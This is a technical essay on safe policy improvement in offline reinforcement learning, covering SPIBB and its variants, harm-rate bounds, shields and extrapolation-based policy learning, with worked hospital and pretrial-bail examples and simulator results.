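Suppose doctors in the small hospital can also give a steroid. They give fluid to 56% of patients, the vasopressor to 40% and the steroid to 4%. The true survival rates are still 65% for fluid and 75% for the vasopressor, and the steroid's is 60%. The unit has 100 records and uses a threshold of 20.

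| Treatment | Survivors in the records | Baseline policy | Policy that trusts the estimates | SPIBB policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 37 of 56 (66%) | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Vasopressor | 30 of 40 (75%) | 40% | 0% | 96% |
| Steroid | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4% | 100% | 4% |

An algorithm that relies only on the estimates would give everyone the steroid. The steroid's true survival rate is 60%, so this policy would be almost nine points worse than the baseline, whose true value is 68.8%. At that rate, four patients out of four survive 13% of the time, so this kind of luck is not unusual. SPIBB keeps giving the steroid to 4% of patients and switches the fluid patients to the vasopressor, which raises the true value to 74.4%. SPIBB's policy and the baseline give the steroid to the same share of patients, so its unknown survival rate does not affect the difference between their values.

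SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are above the threshold. If only fluid had passed, its probability would have stayed at 56%.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a relaxed version, which may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. If only one of the four steroid patients had survived, the relaxed version would stop using the steroid, while SPIBB would still give it to 4% of patients. The relaxed version has no proof of safety, because the steroid's true survival rate no longer cancels out when the new policy is compared with the baseline. But it did better in most of their experiments. A competent baseline tends to avoid poor actions, so rare actions are often bad. The advantage disappeared when a random policy produced the data.

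A threshold of 20 does not make the change in the table safe. With these true survival rates and group sizes, fluid would look better than the vasopressor in roughly one batch of records in seven, and SPIBB would then move patients to fluid, the worse treatment. The proof shows how high the threshold has to be.

### Where each factor in the bound comes from

With probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy satisfies

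V(new) ≥ V(baseline) + estimated gain − [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (2/N∧) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) )

V_max is the largest possible absolute value of a total reward, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. It is never negative, because the baseline satisfies the restriction. The margin ζ is the penalty minus the estimated gain. If the gain is larger than the penalty, ζ is negative and the new policy is a true improvement with the stated probability.

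The penalty has six parts:

- **√(2/N∧).** The chance error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the penalty takes four times as many records.
- **2^|S|.** The proof adds up the errors in the probabilities of all next states. This total is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states, and |S| states can form 2^|S| sets. The proof has to allow for bad luck in each of them.
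- **2|S||A|.** Bad luck can strike at any state-action pair, and in either the transitions or the rewards.
- **V_max.** If the model sends a fraction ε of patients to the wrong next state, the estimated value can be wrong by up to ε × V_max.
- **1/(1 − γ).** Errors at each step add up over the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, this multiplies them by 20.
- **4.** The proof uses the estimated model twice, once for each policy. Each time it allows for an error in the rewards and an error in the transitions. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the bound could be half as large, but had not proved it.

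The logarithm of 2^|S| is about 0.69 × |S|, so the threshold needed for a given margin grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. Most experiments use thresholds between 3 and 20, which are far too low for the bound to be informative.

The steroid drops out of the comparison easily when there is only one decision, but over a longer stay, a rare action also affects which states the patient reaches later. The proof handles this by treating a well-recorded action, together with any rare actions that follow it, as one long action that lasts until the next well-recorded choice. The records contain these long actions in the right proportions only if the baseline produced the data. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on data from a random policy, which the proof does not cover. SPIBB still worked well, except with low thresholds and very few trajectories.

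### The error in the Soft-SPIBB proof

A hard threshold treats an action with 19 records very differently from one with 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Their Soft-SPIBB algorithms may change any probability, but in every state the new policy must satisfy

Σ_a e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

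where e(s,a) is an error term proportional to 1/√N(s,a), and N(s,a) is the number of records of action a in state s. Changes to rarely tried actions therefore use up more of the budget. In the small hospital, a budget just large enough to move all 56 percentage points from fluid to the vasopressor would allow a move of only 26 points from fluid to the steroid.

The safety proof assumed that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along a trajectory. Specifically, there must be a constant κ below 1/γ such that, from any state-action pair, the average error term at the next step under the baseline is at most κ times the current one. Because γκ is less than 1, the discounted effects of later errors shrink and have a finite sum. Other papers repeated the claim that the algorithms were provably safe.

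*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple counterexample. A starting state has a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the records contain N visits to the starting state, they contain on average N/n visits to each final state. The error term is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so it is about √n times as large in the final states as in the starting state. If the visits are unevenly spread, the average error term is even larger.

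The assumption therefore fails when √n is greater than 1/γ, which happens for any discount factor between 0 and 1 if n is large enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, two final states are enough, and with 0.5 it takes five. Collecting more data does not help, because the counts at the start and at the end grow together.

Most real processes branch like this at some point. Scholl and colleagues also checked the randomly generated problems from Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments and, for discount factors above 0.6, found no combination of baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption everywhere. The proof fails without this assumption, but that does not show that the algorithms are unsafe, and they had performed well in experiments.

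The repair adds a second constraint. Let Q(s,a) be the average total reward after taking action a in state s and following the baseline from then on, and let Q̂(s,a) be its estimate, the average return in the records after that action. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ_a Q̂(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σ_a Q̂(s,a) π_b(a|s)

so its choices must look at least as good as the baseline's. The proof starts from an exact identity. The difference between the two policies' values equals the sum of Σ_a Q(s,a) [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)] over the states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. Scholl and colleagues split Q into the estimate Q̂ and its error. The new constraint ensures that the part with Q̂ is never negative. The budget limits the part with the error to at most ε × G_max per visit, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ),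 so with probability at least 1 − δ

V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ε G_max / (1 − γ)

Nadjahi and colleagues had published a similar theorem, but their algorithms did not enforce the constraint it needed. The proof also relies on an inequality that applies to averages of independent observations, and their estimate of Q came from the estimated model instead. Scholl and colleagues average recorded returns, which have to be independent. Returns from two visits to the same state during one hospital stay would normally not be independent.

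Using returns also makes the error term smaller. The proof needs one accurate average for each state-action pair instead of a whole distribution over next states, so the error term no longer contains 2^|S| and depends on the number of states only through its logarithm. But the algorithm that did best in experiments was a different variant, which counts only increases in probability against the budget and also has no proof.

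### Decision points

Sharma and colleagues also use recorded returns, but they change the policy in as few states as possible. An action qualifies if it was taken at least N∧ times in a state and its average return is no lower than the average for all patients in that state. A state with a qualifying action is a decision point. In every other state the algorithm outputs "defer", and the clinician or existing controller decides.

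In the small hospital, 71 of the 100 patients survived. The vasopressor qualifies, with 75% survival in 40 records. Fluid's survival rate is below the average and the steroid has too few records, so the new policy gives everyone the vasopressor. Unlike SPIBB, this method stops using the steroid. It needs no estimate of how well the steroid works, because it compares the vasopressor with the average over all 100 patients, which already includes those given the steroid.

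The bound, for rewards that are never negative, is

V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − [V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (1/N∧) ln( C/δ ) )

where C is the number of state-action pairs that reach the threshold. Adding states that the data rarely or never visit leaves C unchanged. For example, take a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, in which 300 pairs reach the threshold, and set δ at 5%. The logarithm is about 9 here and about 706 in the SPIBB bound. At the same threshold, the penalty is about 50 times smaller than SPIBB's, before SPIBB subtracts its estimated gain.

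The proof divides the failure probability δ among the C pairs, but the data determine which pairs those are, and this kind of argument strictly requires a list fixed in advance. Dividing δ among all |S||A| pairs would avoid the problem. In the example, this would raise the logarithm from 9 to about 12, so most of the advantage would remain.

Recorded returns also help where an action leads to many rare states. Suppose 100 patients received a drug and then ended up in 50 different conditions, two patients in each. A method that lowers the value of every rarely seen state would give the drug a much lower value. But the average outcome of the 100 patients is still a good estimate of how well the drug works when the usual care follows it. Sharma and colleagues built an artificial problem of this type, on which a pessimistic algorithm failed to learn the better action even from relatively large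 data sets.

Deferring works only if the baseline is still available when the policy runs. A tool that advises doctors naturally meets this condition, but a machine without an operator needs a working copy of the old controller.

### When the baseline has to be estimated

SPIBB has to copy the baseline's probabilities, which a hospital can only infer from its records. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates these probabilities from the observed frequencies. If doctors gave the steroid to 4 of the 100 patients in a state, the estimated probability is 4%.

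The new policy can now fall short in two ways. It may be worse than the estimated baseline, and the estimated baseline may be worse than the true one. Suppose the original method guarantees a margin ζ with failure probability δ. With an estimated baseline, the failure probability becomes δ + 2δ′ and the margin becomes

ζ + [2R_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2n )

where R_max is the largest reward in one step, n is the number of trajectories and δ′ is the risk accepted for each of two extra estimates.

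No setting of the algorithm reduces the added term. Raising the count threshold keeps the new policy closer to the estimated baseline but does not make that estimate more accurate. Simão and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable. If a setting could remove the term, someone could take an empty data set, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of doing at least as well as that policy.

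The term shrinks only with more trajectories, not with extra steps in the same trajectories, because later states depend on earlier ones. With 50 states, 4 actions, δ′ at 1% and 10,000 trajectories, the term is about 35% of the largest possible value. Reducing it to 2% would take about 3 million trajectories.

The proof is also less rigorous than the others. It treats the estimated baseline as if it had produced the records, because the estimate fits them at least as well as the true baseline does. Simão and colleagues found that estimating the baseline reduced SPIBB's performance only slightly in small random problems, but Sharma and colleagues found that it made the worst results clearly worse in a gridworld.

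### The theorems attached to deep offline methods

Counting works when there are few enough states for each to recur. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to handle states made up of continuous measurements or images, where the exact same state rarely recurs. Many offline versions lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions or states, so the policy tends to avoid them. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used example, penalizes the values of unseen actions during training.

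Some papers on these methods include a theorem on "safe policy improvement". Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise unfamiliar states, and prove that the resulting policy meets the usual condition with

ζ = 2 [ C_r/(1 − γ) + γ R_max C_T/(1 − γ)² ] × E_s[ c √( E_a[ π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) ] ) ] − estimated gain

Here E_s averages over the states that the new policy visits in the estimated model, E_a averages over its actions, and c is a scaling factor. The form resembles the SPIBB bound, but some of the quantities are hard to obtain.

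| Quantity | Meaning | Can a user compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| R_max and γ | Largest reward per step and discount factor | Usually, from the definition of the problem |
| Estimated gain | New policy's advantage in the estimated model | Yes, by simulating both policies in that model |
| π_b(a\|s) | Behaviour policy's action probabilities | Only as an estimate, unless a known program chose the actions |
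| C_r and C_T | Limits on the errors in estimated rewards and transitions | With a finite number of states, yes; with images or continuous measurements, only under further assumptions |

In a finite problem, the inequality behind SPIBB can supply C_T. For 50 states and 4 actions with δ at 5%, C_T is about 9, and it grows with the square root of the number of states. The errors also depend on the number of records for each state-action pair. For pairs with no records, Chen and colleagues assume "a large yet finite value" in place of the usual error term. With continuous states, almost every pair has no records, so this unspecified value would dominate the result.

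The factor (1 − γ)² makes the bound loose even when everything else is known. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, the transition-error term is 19,800 × R_max × C_T times the average on the right. The values of two policies differ by at most 200 × R_max, so if the estimated gain is small, the theorem rules something out only if C_T times that average is below about 0.01.

The theorem also describes a simpler algorithm than the one Chen and colleagues run. Their analysis starts from a table with a separate value for each state, while the working version uses neural networks. Another of their theorems shows that the estimated values are too low on average if the penalty is large enough, but the minimum size depends on the same kind of unknown constant. In practice, the program adjusts the penalty during training to meet a target the user picks. Chen and colleagues present the theorems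 as guiding principles for the design, which seems the right way to read them. The theorems explain why staying close to the data should help, but they do not give a hospital a margin it could write into a protocol.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) state a similar guarantee in *DOMAIN* for a method that trains partly on artificial data from a learned model. The method avoids estimating the model's uncertainty because neural networks' estimates of it are often unreliable. Avoiding these estimates may well improve performance, but calculating a numerical margin would still require a reliable bound on the model's error.

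### Paying for exploration out of the baseline's earnings

If the small hospital keeps giving the steroid to 4% of patients, it will need about 400 more patients to reach 20 records. An online method can try the steroid more often while limiting the harm from those trials.

Conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, limit how far a program can fall below the baseline when the same decision repeats many times. With high probability, its total reward must at every moment be at least a set fraction of what the baseline alone would have earned. Suppose the fraction is 90% and the program assumes that a trial of a new action earns nothing. It can then try one new action after nine baseline rounds, because nine rounds' worth of reward is exactly 90% of what the baseline would have earned in ten.

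As the program gathers evidence that the new action earns reward, it needs fewer baseline rounds per trial. If it can show that the action earns at least a fraction v of the baseline's reward, each trial requires (0.9 − v)/0.1 baseline rounds, which is four when v is 0.5 and none when v reaches 0.9. Because the condition applies to the running total, the program can also run the baseline rounds first and the trials later. After 900 baseline rounds, it may make 100 trials in a row, even if all of them earn nothing. Safe policy improvement, by contrast, constrains only the value of the final policy.

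When decisions affect later states, one bad trial can spoil many of the steps that follow, so the program has to predict consequences before it acts. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a set of possible models of a machine's behaviour. Before each episode, their program looks for the policy with the highest reward that also keeps expected harm below a limit in every sampled model. Harm, such as hitting obstacles, is measured separately from reward. A further constraint makes the program visit situations where the models are still uncertain. As data accumulate, the models become more alike and more policies stay below the limit in all of them.

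Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used during learning stays within the cost limit, and that the program finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. The proof assumes a known bound B on the initial model's error, at least one starting policy that is safe under every model within that bound, and enough sampled models for one of them to be close to the real machine. For a machine with six state variables, B = 2 and a 5% failure probability, their formula requires at least 490,000 samples, and more if the match has to be close. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, and they have run the method on real hardware. But the guarantee covers expected cost, so a policy can stay within the limit in every episode and still earn less reward than the controller it replaced.

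## What a guarantee about the average leaves out

Because a policy's value is an average, a new policy can raise it and still leave many people worse off. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show this with four imaginary patients, who each have either surgery or medication in each of two rounds. Operating on all four in both rounds gives the highest total outcome, 30, with 18 from the first round and 12 from the second. But in each round, two of the four do worse with surgery than they would have with medication. If everyone has medication in the second round instead, that round's total falls only from 12 to 11.

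| Policy | Total outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery in both rounds | 30 | 1/2 |
| Surgery, then medication | 29 | 1/4 |

The harm rate of an action a, compared with a reference action a′, is

HR(a, a′) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) )

where Y(a) is the outcome a person would have after action a. An algorithm that maximises the average chooses surgery both times. Giving up one unit in 30 would halve the harm.

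Li and colleagues can count the harmed patients because they simulated both outcomes for each one, but nobody can observe both outcomes for a real patient.

### Why a perfect trial leaves the number harmed unknown

Suppose a trial is so large that chance plays no part in its results, and survival is 80% under a new treatment and 70% under the old one. Each patient belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would survive under each treatment. The trial does not reveal the mixture of types. These are the two extremes, per 100 patients:

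| Type of patient | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with either treatment | 70 | 50 |
| Survives only with the new one | 10 | 30 |
| Survives only with the old one | 0 | 20 |
| Dies with either treatment | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 70 patients survive with the old treatment and 80 with the new one, so the trial would give the same result. But in the last column, 20 patients who would have survived with the old treatment die with the new one.

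No mixture can go beyond 20. A patient harmed by the switch dies under the new treatment, and only 20% of patients do. The same patient survives under the old treatment, which gives a second limit of 70%. In general, if p_old and p_new are the survival rates, the share harmed lies between

max(0, p_old − p_new) and min(p_old, 1 − p_new)

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proved that these bounds are the tightest possible without more information about the patients, so more data of the same kind cannot narrow them. The data determine the exact share only in special cases, such as a treatment that everyone survives.

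It is debatable whether this hidden harm should count against a treatment. If nothing distinguishes the 20 patients in advance, everyone has better odds with the new treatment, so choosing it is sensible. Kallus argues that the share of people harmed still matters, both because individuals should be treated fairly and because those who lose out may react in ways that damage an organisation's reputation or operations. The case for the new treatment seems strong, but it weakens once doctors can tell some of the patients apart.

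Suppose a quarter of the patients arrive severely ill and the rest are mild cases:

| Group | Share of patients | Survival, old treatment | Survival, new treatment | Possible harm within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 25% | 10% | 65% | 0 to 10% |
| Mild | 75% | 90% | 85% | 5 to 15% |

Overall survival is still 70% and 80%, but the share harmed must now lie between 3.75% and 13.75%. The lower limit comes entirely from the mild cases, whose survival falls by five points. In general, the harm an analyst can prove is the average loss in the groups that do worse after the switch.

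A better policy based on these groups would also be possible, giving the new treatment only to severe cases. Overall survival would rise to 83.75%, and the switch could harm at most 2.5% of all patients. A hospital could promise that limit without knowing each patient's type.

Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with public and private job counselling. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without information about the participants, the lower bound on harm was zero. Including characteristics recorded beforehand, such as those in an ordinary benefits file, raised the bound above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people would therefore stay unemployed because of the change, although the analysis could not identify them individually.

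### Protecting groups and the worst outcomes

A subgroup guarantee applies the usual condition within each group. The new treatment, given to everyone, beats the old one by ten points on average but would fail a two-point margin among the mild cases. The Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues could check each group with its own constraint.

The main drawback of a separate guarantee for each group is that it needs more data. If a group makes up 5% of patients, the full dataset must be about 20 times as large to give the same precision for that group as for the overall average, and the groups have to share the failure probability δ. The analyst also has to choose the groups, and the guarantees don't protect people who do badly for a reason that isn't in the records.

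A tail guarantee covers the worst outcomes, regardless of who has them. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome in the worst tenth of cases, for example. It depends only on how outcomes are distributed under one policy, so a large trial can measure it.

A policy has not necessarily harmed the people who do worst under it, because they might have done just as badly without it. A trial can only bound the average change among the people whom a switch affects worst. If a switch raises survival from 70% to 80% and the trial gives no information about groups, the worst-affected quarter of patients could have lost anywhere from 0 to 80 percentage points of survival on average.

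### Putting a price on individual harm

Li and colleagues go further and estimate the harm rate in every state, which requires an assumption about the outcomes nobody observes. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a reference action, such as the mildest treatment.
2. Estimate the average and the spread of outcomes for each action in each state.
3. Link the outcomes of each action and the reference action with a copula, a function that specifies how strongly two quantities vary together.
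4. Calculate the harm rate, multiply it by a penalty β, and subtract the result from the recorded outcomes.
5. Run an ordinary offline learning algorithm on the adjusted records.

With the commonly used Gaussian copula and normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

HR(a, a′) = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under action a, r′ and σ′ are the same for the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ describes how closely a person's outcome under one action would track their outcome under the other. No amount of data on single outcomes can reveal it.

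Suppose an action improves outcomes by 1 unit on average, and the standard deviation is 2 under both actions. The harm rate is then 36% if the correlation ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5 and 13% if it is 0.9. If ρ is 1, everyone gains exactly 1 unit and the harm rate is zero. Li and colleagues recommend trying a plausible range of correlations. They also assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome.

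The theorem limits how much the learned policy's harm can differ from that of the best policy for the penalised objective. The limit is tighter if the best action is clearly better than the alternatives in most states. But the theorem does not limit harm relative to the baseline, and with a small β the best penalised policy may harm many people. The method can use a reference policy in place of a single action, which brings it closer to safe policy improvement, but the harm rate still depends on the chosen correlation.

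In simulations, where both outcomes are available, the method caused the least harm of the policies tested. In one of the two settings its average outcome was slightly below that of a policy trained without the penalty. Li and colleagues then used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. These are some of the results:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
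|---|---|---|
| Recorded treatment | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 33.9% |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Learned with β = 3, ρ = 0 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Learned with β = 7, ρ = 0 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

Across every setting tried, the penalty cut the estimated harm rate by 51% to 76% and lowered the outcome by 6% to 19%. These harm rates come from the copula model, so they are not counts of harmed patients. The sensitivity test is also hard to interpret, because the policy learned without a penalty has a harm rate of 26.8% at every correlation ρ, although the formula implies that the rate should change with ρ.

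### Shields against dangerous states

An engineer can list some harmful events in advance, such as a collision or a cracked combustion chamber. A shield is a filter that removes actions that are too likely to lead to such an event, whatever reward they might earn.

A shield usually requires a complete model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds one from recorded data instead. The user lists the unsafe states and the target states, and must know which transitions between states are possible, though not how likely they are. The method then has four steps:

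1. Put an interval around the estimated probability of each transition, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability, within those intervals, of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. This calculation assumes that the safest available actions follow.
3. Allow the action only if that probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk.
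4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, share their probability equally among the allowed actions, and run SPIBB with the blocked actions treated like rarely recorded ones.

If the small hospital's shield blocked the steroid, the 4% of patients who now receive it would be split between the other two treatments, so the shielded baseline would give fluid to 58% and the vasopressor to 42%. SPIBB could then move everyone to the vasopressor, because it would no longer have to keep 4% of patients on the steroid. The improvement guarantee would be relative to this new baseline, not to the doctors' original practice.

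The shield limits the risk of each action, which is weaker than limiting the risk of the whole policy. Suppose a machine can stop safely at any time, or continue with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. With θ at 5%, the shield always allows it to continue, because continuing once and then stopping carries only a 1% risk. But a policy that continues 100 times has a 63% chance of a breakdown. According to the paper, the shield ignores past risk to keep the calculation manageable.

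The intervals also need plenty of data. In a problem with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states per action, it takes about 120 records of an action to bring the margin of error down to 20 percentage points at 90% confidence. The proof assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. In a state where none does, the program allows the action closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good, and the stated risk limit no longer applies.

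The experiments used four simulated problems, including an icy grid with holes and a Pac-Man-style maze with about 118,000 states, and repeated each run 1,000 times. Shielded methods did better than unshielded ones with little data, and the gap generally shrank as the data sets grew. On the icy grid, shielded policies almost never had a negative average reward, which would have meant falling into holes. With very little data, they avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. In the maze, even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the unshielded runs overall.

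These results are good evidence that the filter helps SPIBB in small samples, but the theorem probably does not explain all of the benefit, because the intervals are also widest in small samples. As more data narrowed the intervals, more actions passed the fixed threshold, and the shielded baseline became worse in some of the problems.

### When the present rule never varies

Importance sampling and SPIBB can compare actions only if the records contain more than one action in similar situations. Many official rules, however, always give the same answer for the same facts. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. It adds up points for risk factors such as past violent convictions, and flags anyone with four or more points as at elevated risk of committing a new violent crime. The flag automatically triggers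 a recommendation of cash bail with maximum supervision.

The present rule never flags people with three points and always flags people with five. Without overlap, calculating an importance weight for any change would mean dividing by zero. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates what a different rule might do by assuming a limit on how quickly its effects can change between similar people. It then chooses the rule with the largest worst-case gain over the present one, across all outcomes that fit the data and this assumption. Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret has the same aim, but here the baseline's value does not depend on the model, because the records show directly how the present rule performs. The method keeps the present rule if every change could make things worse, but its safety depends on the assumed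 limit being correct.

The data came from a field experiment with 1,891 first arrests before a single judge. The experimenters randomly decided whether the judge saw the assessment, and showed it in 948 cases. They did not randomise the flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore measure the effect of showing the assessment at each points total, and they extrapolated that effect to people who would receive a different flag under a new rule.

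Among people without a flag, the estimated effect on avoiding violent crime changed by at most 1.6 percentage points from one total score to the next. Tripling this as a precaution gives a limit of 4.8 percentage points per step. The effect of leaving someone with a score of five unflagged can then differ from the effect at a score of three by at most 9.6 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error. Among people with a flag, the estimate jumped by 43 percentage points between neighbouring scores, so the same precaution allows almost any effect from flagging someone with a score below four. The data could therefore support a more lenient threshold, but not a stricter one.

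The best threshold depended on how bad a violent crime is considered compared with an unnecessary flag. If a crime is considered up to seven times as bad, the method raises the threshold from four points to at least six, even with the limit on changes multiplied by ten. Since six is the highest total observed, this would reduce the number of people flagged by 95%. With the limit tripled, the method returns to the present rule once a crime is considered 13 times as bad as an unnecessary flag.

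The experiment suggests a reason for the leniency. When people scored above four points, seeing the assessment made the judge over 30 percentage points more likely to require cash bail. But violent crime did not fall correspondingly among people with five points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used 80% confidence intervals, accepting a 20% risk of error, compared with 5% in most of the earlier examples. Their finite-sample theorem also allows a large loss. With 1,891 cases, a crime weighted as heavily as seven flags and a further 5% failure probability, the allowance for sampling error exceeds 3 units per person, whereas flagging everyone would produce a loss of only 1 unit per person. The lenient threshold is reasonable to test, but the theorem does not usefully limit its possible loss.

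The method supported few other changes. It could reduce the weight given to violent offences if the effects of the risk factors add together, but there was some evidence in separate tests that they interact. The scores for missing a court date and for committing any new crime have six levels each, which left too few comparisons to support a revision. For the bail recommendations, one important part of the grid contained only three cases. The method keeps the present rule in these situations because evidence is lacking, and Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that this does not show the rule is desirable.

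Whether a rule counts as "safe" also depends on whose view of the harms goes into the calculation. A county that treats a flag as a minor harm may keep a rule that an arrested person, who could lose a job while in jail, would consider harmful. Someone who fears violent crime may object that the lenient threshold flags too few people.

### When the baseline is poor or out of date

A policy guaranteed to do no worse than a bad baseline can still be unsafe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about SPIBB, which relies on the baseline being safe and sets no minimum of its own. In the synthetic HIV records, the recorded treatment had a slightly lower estimated outcome than random treatment and a higher estimated harm rate, so a guarantee of doing no worse than the recorded treatment would be almost useless.

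For example, professional bodies once recommended intensive insulin. A policy learned at that time could have matched standard practice exactly and still been worse than looser blood sugar control.

A baseline can also improve after the records end. Suppose survival was 70% in the records, and a new drug has since raised it to 74%. A learned policy that does not use the drug and has 69% survival is within a two-point margin of the old baseline, but it is five points worse than current care. The comparison has to use current practice, which may require new data.

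A relative guarantee can be defended on the grounds that it is meant only to stop a change from making things worse, and a hospital that keeps a poor policy has not added to the harm. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it does not justify calling the result safe. It is also little help to a hospital that already has reason to distrust its current practice.

A better reply is to add a fixed floor:

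V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ and V(new) ≥ V_min

where V_min is the lowest acceptable value. If the baseline is above the floor, an algorithm can still return it when evidence is short. If the baseline is below the floor, keeping it no longer satisfies both conditions. The algorithm then has to find an improvement or report that it has no acceptable policy, and the hospital must look for another source of care.

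A single floor for survival is hard to choose, as the intensive care trials showed. Shielded SPIBB instead combines a guarantee relative to the baseline policy with a limit on dangerous states, and changes the baseline where the baseline breaks that limit. If the shield's intervals have a 10% chance of failing and the improvement guarantee has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 15%.

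The table compares the five types of guarantee. All of them assume that future cases resemble the recorded ones.

| Type | What the user gets | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average | With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's | Enough records of the new actions, or a return to the baseline where records are few; no unmeasured confounding; if the baseline never varies, a correct limit on how quickly effects change |
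| Tail | The average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst tenth, stays above a chosen limit | The same as for the average, with enough records of rare bad outcomes |
| Subgroup | The average condition holds within each listed group | Groups chosen in advance; enough records in every group; a failure probability shared among them |
| Individual | The share of people worse off than under the baseline stays below a chosen limit | For an upper bound, reliable outcome rates under both policies; for an exact share, an untestable assumption about how each person's two outcomes are related |
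| Dangerous state | Each allowed action leaves a way to avoid the listed states with probability at least 1 − θ | A complete list of dangerous states; known possible transitions; enough records for narrow intervals; at least one acceptable action in every state |

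## Tests of the guarantees in simulators

Researchers can check the failure probability δ directly only in simulators, where they know the transition probabilities and can calculate the true value of any policy. They can simulate thousands of data sets and estimate the failure rate as the share of runs in which the new policy falls more than ζ below the baseline. If there are no failures in 10,000 runs, the true rate is almost certainly below 0.05%.

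Many studies also report the average value over the worst 1% of runs. This gives an idea of how bad the failures are, whereas the failure probability only limits how often they happen.

### Random MDPs and Wet Chicken

Scholl and colleagues compared nine algorithms on two small problems, with 10,000 runs of each. The first problem, Random MDPs, uses a new world of 50 states in every run. Each state has four actions, and each action can lead to four other states with random probabilities. The only reward is 1 point for reaching a final state, so the optimal policy is the one that gets there fastest. To make a baseline, the program adds noise to the optimal policy until about 90% of its advantage over random choice remains. It then makes one more state final, to offset the advantage the baseline gets from being based on the optimal policy.

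In the second problem, Wet Chicken, a person paddles a small boat on a river that ends in a waterfall. The river is a five-by-five grid. The reward rises from 0 to 4 as the boat gets closer to the edge, but a boat that goes over has to start again at the far end. One side of the river is turbulent, and the other flows quickly toward the waterfall. At each step the person can drift, paddle back gently or hard, or move left or right. The baseline heads for the middle of the river and paddles back to stay there, but acts at random 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.95, its value is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for purely random choices and 43.1 for the best possible policy.

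Most of the algorithms belong to one of two classes. Penalising algorithms lower the estimated value of actions with few records. Restricting algorithms, which include SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB, limit how far the new policy can move from the baseline. Penalising algorithms did better on average on both problems, especially with large data sets, while restricting algorithms generally did better in the worst 1% of runs.

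The main exception was DUIPI, a penalising algorithm that estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the estimated value. With plenty of data, its worst runs on Random MDPs were better than those of any other algorithm tested. It did poorly on Wet Chicken, apparently because it misjudged the variance.

On Wet Chicken, an algorithm that trusted the estimates did so badly in its worst runs that the results were outside the chart's range. Several of the cautious algorithms also performed better than it on average, so caution helped even when safety was not the goal.

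Within the restricting class, algorithms with valid safety proofs did not perform better than those without. A variant of Soft-SPIBB that has no proof performed best on both problems. The original Soft-SPIBB, whose proof is wrong, came second, slightly ahead of the repaired version. The original SPIBB, which has a valid proof, and its relaxed version came last.

Scholl and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings by trying a range of values and keeping those that performed best. A hospital with only past records could not do this because it can't measure true performance, so the algorithms would probably do somewhat worse there.

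### How many records a useful guarantee needs

The settings that performed best give no useful guarantee. On Wet Chicken, SPIBB performed best with a count threshold of 7. At that threshold and a δ of 5%, its bound allows a loss of about 4,300 before subtracting the estimated gain, although every policy's value lies between 0 and 80. The repaired Soft-SPIBB performed best with a δ of 1, which allows the guarantee to fail in every run.

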